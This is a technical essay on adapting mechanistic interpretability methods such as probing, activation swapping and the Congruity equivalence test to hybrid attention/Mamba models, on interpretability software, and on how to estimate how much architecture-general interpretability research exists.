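Causal abstraction can test whether two networks carry out the same algorithm, but someone has to propose the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test that skips this step. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such network, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses a sample:

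1. Find parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change those parts to create variants that should still use the same algorithm.
3. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
4. Record a, how often a variant of network 1 is at least as close to another variant of network 1 as to a variant of network 2. Record b, the same figure for network 2.

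The score is

1 − |a + b − 1|

If the networks use the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart, so a and b should both be about 0.5 and the score about 1. If each network's variants are always closest to each other, a and b are both 1 and the score is 0. A weakness of the formula is that a = 1 and b = 0 also gives a score of 1, which could happen if one network's variants were nearly identical and the other's were very different from each other.

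Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on transformers built to run known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers included each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers, and two looked for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they built 100 transformers of different sizes. Congruity scores were high between transformers with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 between transformers with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted.

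They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying who received something in a sentence. Earlier circuit studies had found one algorithm in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Congruity scores matched this split, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Congruity can't supply that explanation, and a high score on one task isn't evidence of similarity on others.

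In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts different kinds of token. The score was 0.48 for all tokens together and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, whose prediction they expected to depend mostly on grammar.

Sun and Toneva also proved upper and lower bounds that relate similarity of representations to equivalence of interpretations. The bounds are loose when very different networks can implement the same interpretation, which is likely across architectures.

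All the experiments used transformers. The theory doesn't require attention, but the linear comparison could be a problem for other designs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that geometry can differ by architecture even when the computation is the same, and Mamba's one-token delay would put matching information at different positions. Either could produce a low Congruity score for two models that use the same algorithm. Before comparing a transformer with a Mamba model, researchers could build both to carry out the same known algorithm and check that the score is high.

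## Adapting a method to an unfamiliar architecture

When a method finds something in a transformer but not in another kind of network, the networks may really differ, or the researcher may have adapted the method badly. The following procedure makes it easier to tell which:

1. Draw the network's computational graph and mark every path that carries information between layers or between tokens.
2. Write down what the method requires.
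3. Choose the closest site in the new network, and note what it leaves out.
4. Reproduce a known result on a transformer, using the adapted code.
5. Run the method on a matched pair of networks, which share their training data, tokenizer and size but not their architecture.
6. Add controls, including an untrained network, random directions and several random seeds.
7. Intervene to check that the network uses what the method found.
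8. Report the sites and models where the method failed.

A hypothetical hybrid language model has eight layers. Layers 4 and 8 use attention, and the other six are Mamba-2 layers. Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, describes the same three-to-one ratio in Qwen3-Next, which has 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers. The hypothetical model's input is "Ann hid the key in the red box", then 20 words about the weather, then "The key is in the box that is". A researcher has a linear probe that works on the residual stream of transformers, and wants to know whether this model retains the colour while it processes the words about the weather.

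### Drawing the graph

Within a single token, the layers of this hybrid communicate only through the residual stream. Information can pass from one token to a later one in three ways:

- The attention layers store keys and values for every earlier token.
- Each Mamba-2 layer updates a state by S ← αS + vkᵀ and outputs Sq.
- A short convolution in each Mamba-2 layer mixes a token with the few before it.

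When the model generates several tokens, its output is another path, because the model reads each token back as input. *SinkState* (2026) notes that later variants of linear attention change only the state's forgetting mechanism, so nearly the same graph applies to them.

The graph suggests that a probe on the residual stream could miss information held in a layer's state. The state S passes from token to token within its own layer, and the other layers receive only Sq, the result of applying S to the current query q. Anything q doesn't retrieve stays out of the residual stream.

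### What each method requires

A linear probe doesn't need attention, so it should be possible to use one on the hybrid. The table lists the requirements for linear probes and the other methods.

| Method | What it needs | Families where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Inputs with removable parts | Convolutional networks, vision transformers, classifiers that aren't neural networks |
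| Integrated gradients | Input gradients, a baseline, an output without jumps | Convolutional networks, LSTMs, vision transformers |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | A rule for every kind of layer | Transformers, Mamba |
| Influence functions | Parameters, training data, gradients | Transformers |
| Linear probes, steering vectors | Activation vectors, labelled or contrasting examples, a linear code | Transformers, Mamba, RWKV, GRUs (probes only) |
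| Logit lens, tuned lens | A residual stream whose blocks normalise their input | Transformers, Mamba, RWKV |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients from the final layer back to the site | Transformers, Mamba, a hybrid |
| Activation oracles | Activations from a language model | Transformers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Many recorded activations | Transformers, Mamba, Gated DeltaNet, RWKV, diffusion language models |
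| Activation patching, circuit discovery | Matched inputs, the ability to overwrite activations | Transformers, Mamba, hybrids, mixture-of-experts models |
| Causal abstraction | A proposed algorithm, a map from its variables to activations | Transformers, an LSTM |
| Parameter decomposition | Weight matrices, gradients, data | Toy networks, small transformers |
| Local learning coefficient | Parameters, gradients, data, a reliable sampler | Deep linear networks, a convolutional network, transformers |
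| Belief-state regression | A known process that generated the data | Transformers, simple recurrent networks, GRUs |
| CKA, nearest neighbours | Activations from two networks on the same inputs | Image networks, transformers, Mamba, older recurrent networks |
| Crosscoders | Activations from two networks on the same text | Transformers, including mixture-of-experts models |

Some of these attempts failed, and others required substantial changes. For example, relevance propagation needed new rules for Mamba's activation function, selective state and output gate (*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, 2026).

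### Choosing where to read

In a small example, one recurrent head in the hybrid has a 2-by-2 state. It writes v = (2, 1) for a red box and v = (−2, 1) for a blue box, both under the key (1, 0). For every weather word, it writes under the key (0, 1), and α is 0.99.

After 20 weather words, the first column of the state is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, times its original value. That gives (1.64, 0.82) for red and (−1.64, 0.82) for blue, which a linear probe can easily separate. But while the model processes the weather words, its query is (0, 1), so Sq returns only the second column, which is unrelated to the colour. If the other heads behave similarly, a probe on the residual stream does no better than chance at these tokens. At the end of the prompt, the query becomes (1, 0) and the colour reappears in the residual stream. When Wang and Reid tested Mamba-2, "Seattle" disappeared and returned in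 much the same way.

The researcher should therefore read the states as well. If each layer has 16 heads with 128-by-128 states, its states contain 262,144 numbers, compared with perhaps 2,048 in the residual stream. A linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit any labels on 1,000 training examples.

One solution is to multiply each head's state by the query the layer computes at the end of the prompt, which is how the network reads the state. This leaves 2,048 numbers, but it misses anything stored under other keys. It also misses the keys and values in layers 4 and 8, which may hold the colour too.

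### Known results and matched pairs

Before probing the hybrid, the researcher runs the new code on a transformer with published probe results. If the scores don't match, the problem is probably in the code. Patching a run with its own activations is another quick test.

The hybrid also needs a matched transformer, like the Pythia model that *Towards Universality* paired with Mamba. Both models should be able to do the task. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026), a study of twelve models, required at least 60% accuracy before testing a model. If the hybrid only guesses the colour, a failed probe is no evidence about where the hybrid would store the colour if it could remember it.

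The matched transformer can also prevent a false conclusion. If it keeps the colour only in the keys and values stored at the word "red", the residual-stream probe would fail at the weather words in both models, and the failure would not be evidence that the architectures differ.

### Controls

An untrained Mamba-2 layer still writes every word into its state. A probe may therefore detect "red" in that state, much as sparse autoencoders find word features in randomly initialized transformers. If the probe scores 0.95 on the trained hybrid and 0.93 on an untrained copy, the result mostly shows that the state still retains information about the word.

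*LoopVL* (2026) notes that probe accuracy can partly reflect the capacity of the probe. Training the same probe on shuffled labels tests for this. Wang and Reid used permuted states as a control when they combined readings from the state and the residual stream. For steering, the equivalent control is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Repeating everything with several seeds, for both the probe and the network if possible, shows how much the results vary when the architecture stays the same.

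Trying many sites also produces lucky successes. The hybrid has eight layer outputs and six states, so probing each at three positions takes 42 probes. If none of these sites contained the colour and each probe had an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance of at least one false success would be 88%. Readers can't see this risk if a report mentions only the best site.

### Swapping the two kinds of memory

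The researcher can test whether the hybrid uses the colour in its states by running it on a red prompt and a blue prompt, then combining the stored keys and values from one run with the states from the other. Suppose the keys and values raise the score of the colour they hold by 4 relative to the other colour, and the states raise the score of theirs by 1.

| Keys and values from | States from | Red's lead over blue | Answer |
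|---|---|---|---|
| Red prompt | Red prompt | 5 | Red |
| Red prompt | Blue prompt | 3 | Red |
| Blue prompt | Red prompt | −3 | Blue |
| Blue prompt | Blue prompt | −5 | Blue |

Swapping only the states doesn't change the answer, but it lowers the odds of red from about 148:1 to about 20:1. Someone who recorded only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its states.

This could explain a disagreement about real hybrids. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a context, kept only the stored keys and values or only the recurrent states, and then asked a question. With only the keys and values, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving items from a dictionary or list. With only the states, accuracy fell to zero. The states carried instructions about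 which language to use. On that task, the models kept 70–80% of their full accuracy with only the states, compared with about 1% with only the keys and values.

Removing one memory puts a model in an unusual condition, which might cause some of these failures. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined memories from two contexts, as in the example. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's fact came from the context that supplied the keys and values, and its language came from the context that supplied the states. They concluded that the state doesn't work as an addressable memory, meaning the model can't look up a particular item in it.

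Kale and colleagues found that, in some hybrid models, the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer affect the answer. Their prompt said that a ball belonged to Alice, that Alice was in the garden and that Bob was in the kitchen, then asked where the ball was. They replaced the states in those layers with states from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7, compared with using states from a prompt without the swap. Swapping two places that the question didn't ask about multiplied the odds by only 1.06. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, and three showed none.

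These effects changed the odds but not the models' usual top answer, so an accuracy score would have missed them. The two studies also ran these tests on different models. Together they suggest that some hybrids can retrieve information from their recurrent states, but attention usually has much more influence on the answer.

Interventions can also show that a probe has found information the network no longer uses. Kale and colleagues copied the residual vector at the last token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. If the vector carried "Alice" in a usable form, the answer should change to Alice's location in the second story. This effect was strongest just before an attention layer and fell across it, as the model turned the name into a location. In three hybrids the effect disappeared completely, yet a linear probe could still read the name.

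*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) removed components from hybrid models to test whether retrieval depends only on attention. Kale and colleagues swapped activations instead, to avoid the unnatural states that ablation can cause.

### Telling failures apart

If the probe detects no colour in the hybrid even though the model answers correctly, replacing all the activations at the site with those from a blue prompt helps identify why.

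| Reason for the failure | Effect of replacing the whole site | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong site | None, but replacing another site changes the answer | Other paths in the graph and neighbouring tokens |
| Wrong form of representation | The answer or its odds move towards blue | A non-linear probe, or the network's own way of reading the site |
| No such mechanism | No site has the effect that the hypothesis predicts | A different hypothesis |
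| Faulty code | None anywhere, even when every path is replaced at once | A swap that is certain to have an effect |

A probe that reads the wrong token can seem to be reading the wrong layer. Mamba's convolution often delays information by one token, so a probe at the word "red" might miss information written to the state at the next token. A probe can also fail because it assumes the wrong form of representation. Linear probes failed on the small GRUs that stored order by magnitude, even though editing the state changed the GRUs' output.

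Showing that a mechanism is absent takes more evidence than showing that it is present. Sometimes the architecture rules it out. RecurrentGemma-9B updates each number in its state separately, so it has no matrix of keys and values for a query to search. But a model can also lack the mechanism when its architecture allows it. Kale and colleagues found no such lookup in Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, although they found one in the 9-billion-parameter model that Nvidia pruned and distilled from it. They also found none in Nemotron-H when the answers were numbers instead of places. Because they reported these negative results, readers can see that neither the architecture nor the training data is enough to establish whether a model uses the lookup.

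The wording of a claim also affects what a failure rules out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends stating whether a claim concerns what a network computes, the algorithm it uses, or the parts that carry the algorithm out. These three levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr. For the hybrid, the three claims could be "it recalls the colour", "it looks up the colour under the object's key" and "layer 6 stores the colour". Finding nothing in layer 6 is evidence only against the third claim.

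Faulty code can make an edit to a model's state appear to have no effect. HuggingFace maintains transformers, a software library that many researchers use to run open models. According to transformers' *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, the library's recurrent layers for Qwen3.5 used a stored state only when the next input was a single token. With a longer input, they started again from zero without warning. Someone who edited the state and then entered a whole question would have seen no effect. Afendulev and colleagues' result on language suggests that their code did not have this fault, since the states could not have carried the instruction if the code had ignored them.

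### Software in 2026

Some interpretability libraries work with any PyTorch model. Others use the same names for corresponding parts of many models, which makes code easier to reuse, but these libraries are usually built for transformers.

| Library | Networks supported | Access to recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Any value the user can locate in the model's code |
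| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | Similar access, with more than 25 ready-made methods |
| nnterp | 26 classes of transformer | None |
| TransformerLens 3 | 48 architectures at release, mostly transformers | Experimental |
| hybridlens (early test version) | Jamba and Zamba2 hybrids | Sparse autoencoders and ablation |

nnsight lets a researcher read or change values while a model runs, take gradients, and run large models on remote machines. It also works with diffusion models. But the user has to know where each architecture keeps its state. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) compares several libraries and notes that nnsight has no ready-made interpretability methods, while captum has more than 35 for attribution but no general way to intervene. Poupart developed TDHook and chose the features in the comparison to highlight its strengths.

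*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a layer on top of nnsight that gives transformer parts standard names and checks that interventions affect the output. These checks caught a change in HuggingFace's library that made some layers return an array instead of a list of arrays. Code that took the first item would then get the first prompt in the batch, without an error message. This is a good reason to rerun a known result after every software update.

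Earlier versions of TransformerLens, a popular library for studying language models, rebuilt every model in a single transformer format. The new version keeps the original model and adds an adapter for each architecture (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Larson calls the support for state-space and hybrid models "rough, proof-of-concept". According to the project's description, the main verification benchmark doesn't cover state-space models because it has "transformer-shaped assumptions", although the Mamba adapters have separate tests.

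The adapter for Gated DeltaNet exposes the queries, keys, values and gates while the model reads a prompt, but only each layer's input and output while it generates text. It can also calculate attention-like weights, but the formula on TransformerLens' *gated_delta_net module* page leaves out the delta rule's erasure. In the earlier example, where a state held 5 and the next token wrote 7 under the same key, the formula gives 0.9 × 5 + 7 = 11.5, while the layer returns 7. The page warns only about a different error, which comes from query and key normalisation.

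PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists hybridlens as a library made specifically for hybrids. For the eight-layer example, using HuggingFace's library directly may be simpler, because *Release v5.5.0* added standard storage for the memories of Mamba and hybrid models. The researcher can pause the model after the last weather word, read or replace the stored states, and let it continue.

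### When a finding generalises

Suppose the researcher finds a lookup in the hybrid and a similar one in the matched transformer. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean to call two such mechanisms the same, and what would justify expecting to find the mechanism in a third model. Trott compares studying one model to drawing a sample from a population and suggests five ways mechanisms can correspond.

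| Correspondence | What the two networks share | Question for the colour example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A part that does the same job | Does some part of each model look up the colour? |
| Developmental | The time in training when it appears | Does the lookup appear after the same number of tokens? |
| Positional | Its absolute or relative depth | Is it about three quarters of the way through each model? |
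| Relational | Its interactions with other parts | Does it depend on an earlier part that links the key to the box? |
| Configurational | Its region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Do the two models arrange colours in the same way? |

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that focus on the previous token. The score for a head is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it. In a four-token sentence, shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for the last three tokens give a score of 0.8. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories for Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine random seeds, and Trott scored each model at 16 points in training.

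The heads appeared at very similar times across models. In most models the score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher values.

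The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A finding such as "layer 3 attends to the previous token" might not hold even for the same model trained with a different seed.

The experiment measured where heads direct their attention but did not test whether the models need those heads. All the models were transformers trained on the same data, which makes this an easy case for generalisation. Trott chose it deliberately, reasoning that a claim about generality should at least hold there.

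Functional correspondence is the most useful place to start with a new architecture. Trott considers it the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and researchers can often test it without finding matching parts. Comparing positions or timing is most informative when researchers also know how much these vary between seeds. If the colour lookup moves by two layers between copies of the transformer, finding it two layers later in the hybrid is not evidence that the architecture caused the shift.

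## Measuring how much research is being done

The counts described below group research by its aim or by the organisation that does it. They don't separate out work that applies to several architectures, so they don't directly show how many people do this work or whether more are needed.

### Existing counts

Two surveys give a rough picture, based on expert judgement rather than counts. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of mechanistic research had focused on three model families, which were convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. BERT and GPT are both transformers, so these families cover only two architectures. In 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that the methods in their survey had been developed and tested mainly on transformers that generate text token by token. The aims of the main research programmes mostly don't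 depend on architecture, but nearly all of their representative work uses transformers. Barez and colleagues chose transformers as their main subject, so a survey with a different scope might have found more work on other architectures.

The most detailed list of papers is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey that covers December 2024 to November 2025. It collects more than 3,000 links and sorts about 800 of them into research agendas. For most agendas, it also estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on them, where two people who each work half-time count as one FTE. Fourteen of the agendas concern interpretability, and the page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* on the review's website gives the number of papers in each.

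| Agenda | Papers | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mostly sparse autoencoders) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Activation engineering (mostly steering) | 15 | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | 12 | 30–60 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 50–100 |
| Nine other agendas | 87 | 134–374 |
| Sum | 202 | 384–934 |

The sums are too high because a person or paper can appear under several agendas. For example, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* appears under both lie detectors and monitoring concepts, and the same ten researchers appear under two of the agendas.

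The review listed only about 300 links in 2024. The number more than doubled in a year, probably mostly because of better searching. The authors estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have raised the total to only 360, and they say that they also looked harder.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active organisations had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on technical AI safety in September 2025. Ten of these organisations are labelled "interpretability", and together they had an estimated 122 FTEs. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess for each organisation.

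Each organisation gets only one label, which distorts the figure for interpretability. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards it, but none of the 30 at Google DeepMind, which has a mechanistic interpretability team, do. The total may also be too low. A commenter noticed that the 2025 analysis had raised the estimates for earlier years, and calculated that if this pattern continued, the current figure would be 50–100% too low. The author replied that part of the change came from a simpler model of how organisations grow.

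Other counts are less useful for this purpose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked at papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its abstract reports 80 relevant papers between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into nine approaches to safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most, but the comparison doesn't show how many work on interpretability.

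Funding is harder to measure. The shallow review names the funders of most agendas, including AI companies and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, but doesn't compile funding figures.

The titles in the review suggest that little of the work concerns architectures other than transformers. Of the 90 papers listed under sparse coding, reverse engineering and representation geometry, none mentions Mamba, RWKV or state-space models in its title. One title mentions a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and another mentions diffusion models, which generate images from text. But titles don't reliably show which architectures a paper covers. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, also on these lists, tested GRUs and simple recurrent networks as well as transformers.

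### Deciding which papers count

A better count needs a rule for which papers to include. There are at least three reasonable ones:

- **General by design:** the developers intend the method for any architecture, or for a broad class of them.
- **Tested on several families:** the paper reports results on at least two families of architecture.
- **Adaptation:** the paper adapts an existing method to a family it wasn't designed for.

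If the count included papers whose methods could in principle work on other architectures, it would cover almost everything. Any study that trains a linear probe on a transformer would qualify, because every neural network has activations.

Measuring this research also requires a definition of an architecture family. One option is to group networks by whether they move information between positions through attention, a recurrent state or convolution. Llama and Pythia would then belong to one family, and Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet to another. A diffusion language model built on a transformer would be in the same family as Llama, even though many tools need changes to work on it. Hybrids could be a separate family or count as members of two. It is best to settle these questions before reading the papers, when nobody knows which answer would give the more striking result.

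An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose there are 2,000 interpretability papers from one year, and a researcher reads a random sample of 200.

| Rule | Papers in the sample | Estimate for all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General by design and tested on several families | 2 | 20 |
| Tested on several families | 7 | 70 |
| Any of the three rules | 12 | 120 |
| Could in principle work on other architectures | 150 | 1,500 |

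Someone could report 1% to argue that the topic is neglected, or 75% to argue that it isn't. The share also depends on the pool, and would fall from 6% to 2% if the same 120 papers were counted in a wider pool of 6,000 papers on explaining AI systems. It helps to report the number of papers as well as the percentage.

### Papers, people or money

Papers are the easiest unit to count, but a short blog post and a year-long project each count as one. In the shallow review, sparse coding has almost 15 times as many papers as pragmatic interpretability (44 against 3), but less than twice as many estimated FTEs (50–100 against 30–60).

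FTEs measure effort more directly. For a topic spread across organisations, the best way to estimate FTEs is probably to ask each qualifying paper's authors how much time they spent on it. Three authors who each spent half a year on a project contributed 1.5 FTEs for that year, even if their organisation mainly works on something else.

Funding figures include the cost of computing, which FTE counts leave out. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of transcoder on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. But measuring research by funding makes expensive methods look more important. A study that probes ten architectures on one graphics card could cost less than a single large training run on a transformer and provide more evidence about whether a method works across architectures.

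### Finding the papers

The shallow review searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. It also collected forum posts, several existing reading lists and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. This approach suits a review of safety research, but it could easily miss a paper on attribution maps for Mamba that never mentions safety.

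A search for architecture-general work should combine terms for methods with terms for architectures. Method terms include "probing", "attribution", "sparse autoencoder" and "circuit". Architecture terms include "state-space", "recurrent", "hybrid" and "diffusion language model", along with phrases such as "architecture-agnostic". The search should cover conference proceedings, forums and company research pages, because some interpretability work never appears as a formal paper. Following the citations of papers already found will usually add a few more.

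Counts of papers can include duplicates. Paulo and colleagues' study of recurrent networks appeared in 2024 as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* and again in 2025 under a slightly different title, so a program that compares only titles could count it twice, once in each year.

Language models can help with the sorting but also introduce errors. The shallow review found that its automated filter systematically missed papers, so its team also went through the links by hand. Even so, someone from the company AE Studio reported that three titles in an early version didn't exist, although their links led to real work, and that one listed critique didn't seem to exist. The team has since corrected the titles.

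Two separate searches can give an estimate of how many papers both of them missed. In another invented example, one search finds 90 qualifying papers, another finds 60, and 45 are in both. The second search found half of the papers in the first (45 of 90). If it found half of all qualifying papers, there must be 120 in total:

total ≈ (90 × 60) / 45 = 120

The two searches found 105 different papers between them, so about 15 are missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but a famous paper is more likely to turn up in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

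### Classifying a random sample

Reading every paper in a large pool takes too long, so it makes sense to classify a random sample. Two people should classify the sample separately, because any classification rules will leave some borderline cases.

Suppose two raters read the 200 papers in the earlier invented sample. Both say that 9 papers qualify and that 183 don't. The first rater alone accepts another 5, and the second alone accepts another 3. They agree on 192 papers, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But when a category is rare, two people agree most of the time just by saying no. The first rater accepted 7% of the papers and the second accepted 6%, so they would agree by chance on

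0.07 × 0.06 + 0.93 × 0.94 = 87.8%

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.960 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.67

This is reasonable agreement, but the raters agreed on only 9 of the 17 papers that at least one of them accepted. They should discuss the other 8. If the disagreements have a common cause, such as how to treat hybrids, they should clarify the rule and classify the sample again.

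Suppose they settle on 12 qualifying papers, or 6%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure. For a share p in a sample of n, a good 95% interval is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. In a pool of 2,000, that is between about 70 and 200 papers. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.7% to 9.3%, and it works badly for rare categories. If no papers in the sample qualified, it would give an interval of exactly 0% to 0%.

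Precision gets expensive quickly. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many papers, or 800 in this case.

### Correcting for classification errors

Suppose that a language model had classified the 200 papers instead, and that it also accepted 12. Its errors now matter as well as the sampling. Its sensitivity is the share of qualifying papers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of other papers that it rejects. Tests on papers that people have already classified give estimates of both. The corrected share is then

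(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3.9%. That is 78 papers in the full pool instead of 120.

The correction is large because so few papers qualify. If 3.9% of the pool qualifies, then about 8 of the 200 papers in the sample do, and the model accepts about 6 of them. It also wrongly accepts 3% of the other 192, or about 6 more, so about half of the papers it accepts don't qualify.

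Small changes in specificity have a large effect on the result:

| Specificity | Corrected share | Papers in a pool of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 27 |
| 97% | 3.9% | 78 |
| 99% | 6.3% | 127 |

Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point would require checking the model against about 1,100 non-qualifying papers, which is more reading than the model was supposed to save. The correction also widens the interval. Applying the formula to both ends of the Wilson interval gives 0.6% to 9.3%, or about 12 to 190 papers, even if the model's error rates are known exactly.

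A better approach is to use the model as a filter. It classifies all 2,000 papers, and people read every paper it accepts plus a random sample of those it rejects. Suppose it accepts 120 papers, of which 62 qualify. People then read 200 of the 1,880 rejected papers and find 2 more that qualify. That suggests the model missed about 19 papers in total, so the estimate for the whole pool is 81. The Wilson interval for the missed papers runs from about 5 to 67, which gives a range of 67 to 129 for the pool. People read 320 papers in all, and they don't need to know the model's error rates.

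The final report should give the range, the dates, the pool and the inclusion rule, and the result under at least one other rule. It should also list the classified papers so that readers can apply a different rule without starting again.

### A demonstration with eleven papers

The next table applies the three rules to papers from 2025 and 2026. Four of the five 2025 papers, including *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* by Shabalin and colleagues, come from the shallow review's interpretability lists. The fifth, by Paulo and colleagues, is one of the transfer studies that Barez and colleagues cite. The 2026 papers are a selection from those discussed in earlier sections. The table demonstrates the rules, but it can't be used to estimate how many such papers exist because its papers didn't come from a systematic database search.

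| Paper | General by design | Tested on several families | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| *Structural Inference* (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shabalin and colleagues (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues (2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
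| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) | Yes | No | No |
| *WriteSAE* (2026) | No | Depends | Yes |
| *DLM-Scope* (2026) | No | Depends | Yes |
| *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) | No | Depends | Yes |
| *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) | No | Yes | No |
| *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) | No | Yes | No |

"Depends" marks papers whose status changes with how a family is defined. *WriteSAE* covers several recurrent layers, *DLM-Scope* compares diffusion models with ordinary language models, both of which are transformers, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* covers Mamba models and a hybrid.

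All eleven papers meet at least one rule, but only one covers a method that is general by design and tests it on clearly different families. The other three papers on general methods tested them only on transformers or toy networks, while most of the tests on several families used methods designed for a particular kind of network. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, the most obvious gap would be in testing the methods that people already call general.

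The table leaves out the Sokoban paper from the shallow review because it is harder to classify. The paper studies a recurrent network, which is unusual in 2025, but researchers have interpreted recurrent networks since the early 1990s. Whether it adapts a method to a new architecture family depends on whether "new" means new to the method or new to the field.

### Judging whether the amount is enough

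Comparing headcounts with other fields doesn't help much, because different problems need very different numbers of people. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one commenter gave examples ranging from about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme to one for the law of gravitation.

A more useful test is to pick an architecture that companies already deploy and list what an auditor can do with it. For a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, someone could check whether working tools exist for attribution, probing, steering, reading the recurrent state and tracing circuits, and whether anyone outside the original team has used them successfully. A small amount of research may be enough if the important tools exist, but if they are missing a year after deployment, there is too little research or it is going to the wrong projects.

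The list should also record which tools came from dedicated work and which were by-products of other research. Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on transformers, but they also worked on Mamba's residual stream with few changes. By-products like this are valuable and take little extra work, but they tend to cover the parts that a new architecture shares with the old one. To read Gated DeltaNet's matrix memory, researchers had to design a new kind of dictionary specifically for it. A field with many by-products and little dedicated work could look well supplied with tools while the least familiar parts of new models remained unexamined.

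#### Dependence on a few groups

A count can also fail to show how much depends on a few organisations. The ten organisations labelled "interpretability" in the field-growth analysis have 122 FTEs in total, and 69% of these are at just three: Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) and Transluce (15). The sum of the squares of each organisation's share, a standard measure of concentration, is about 0.20. The inverse is about 5, so the ten organisations are about as concentrated as five of equal size would be.

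Research on individual methods is probably concentrated in fewer groups than research in the field as a whole. For example, one group produced nearly all of the published work on parameter decomposition. If that group moved to another topic, the total number of papers might barely change, but progress on parameter decomposition could stop.

Organisations can change direction or close. The field-growth analysis lists three technical safety groups that closed in 2024, with an estimated 25 FTEs between them. Removing the largest group from the count shows which methods would still have someone working on them if that group closed or changed direction. Counting independent replications also helps, because ten papers from one team may share the same mistake.

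#### Unpublished work in companies

Public counts miss an unknown amount of work inside AI companies. Sharkey and colleagues point out that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. The shallow review used only public information and says its estimates are therefore off by an unknown factor. A company that changes its architecture has good reasons to adapt its own monitoring tools, but it may not want to reveal the new architecture.

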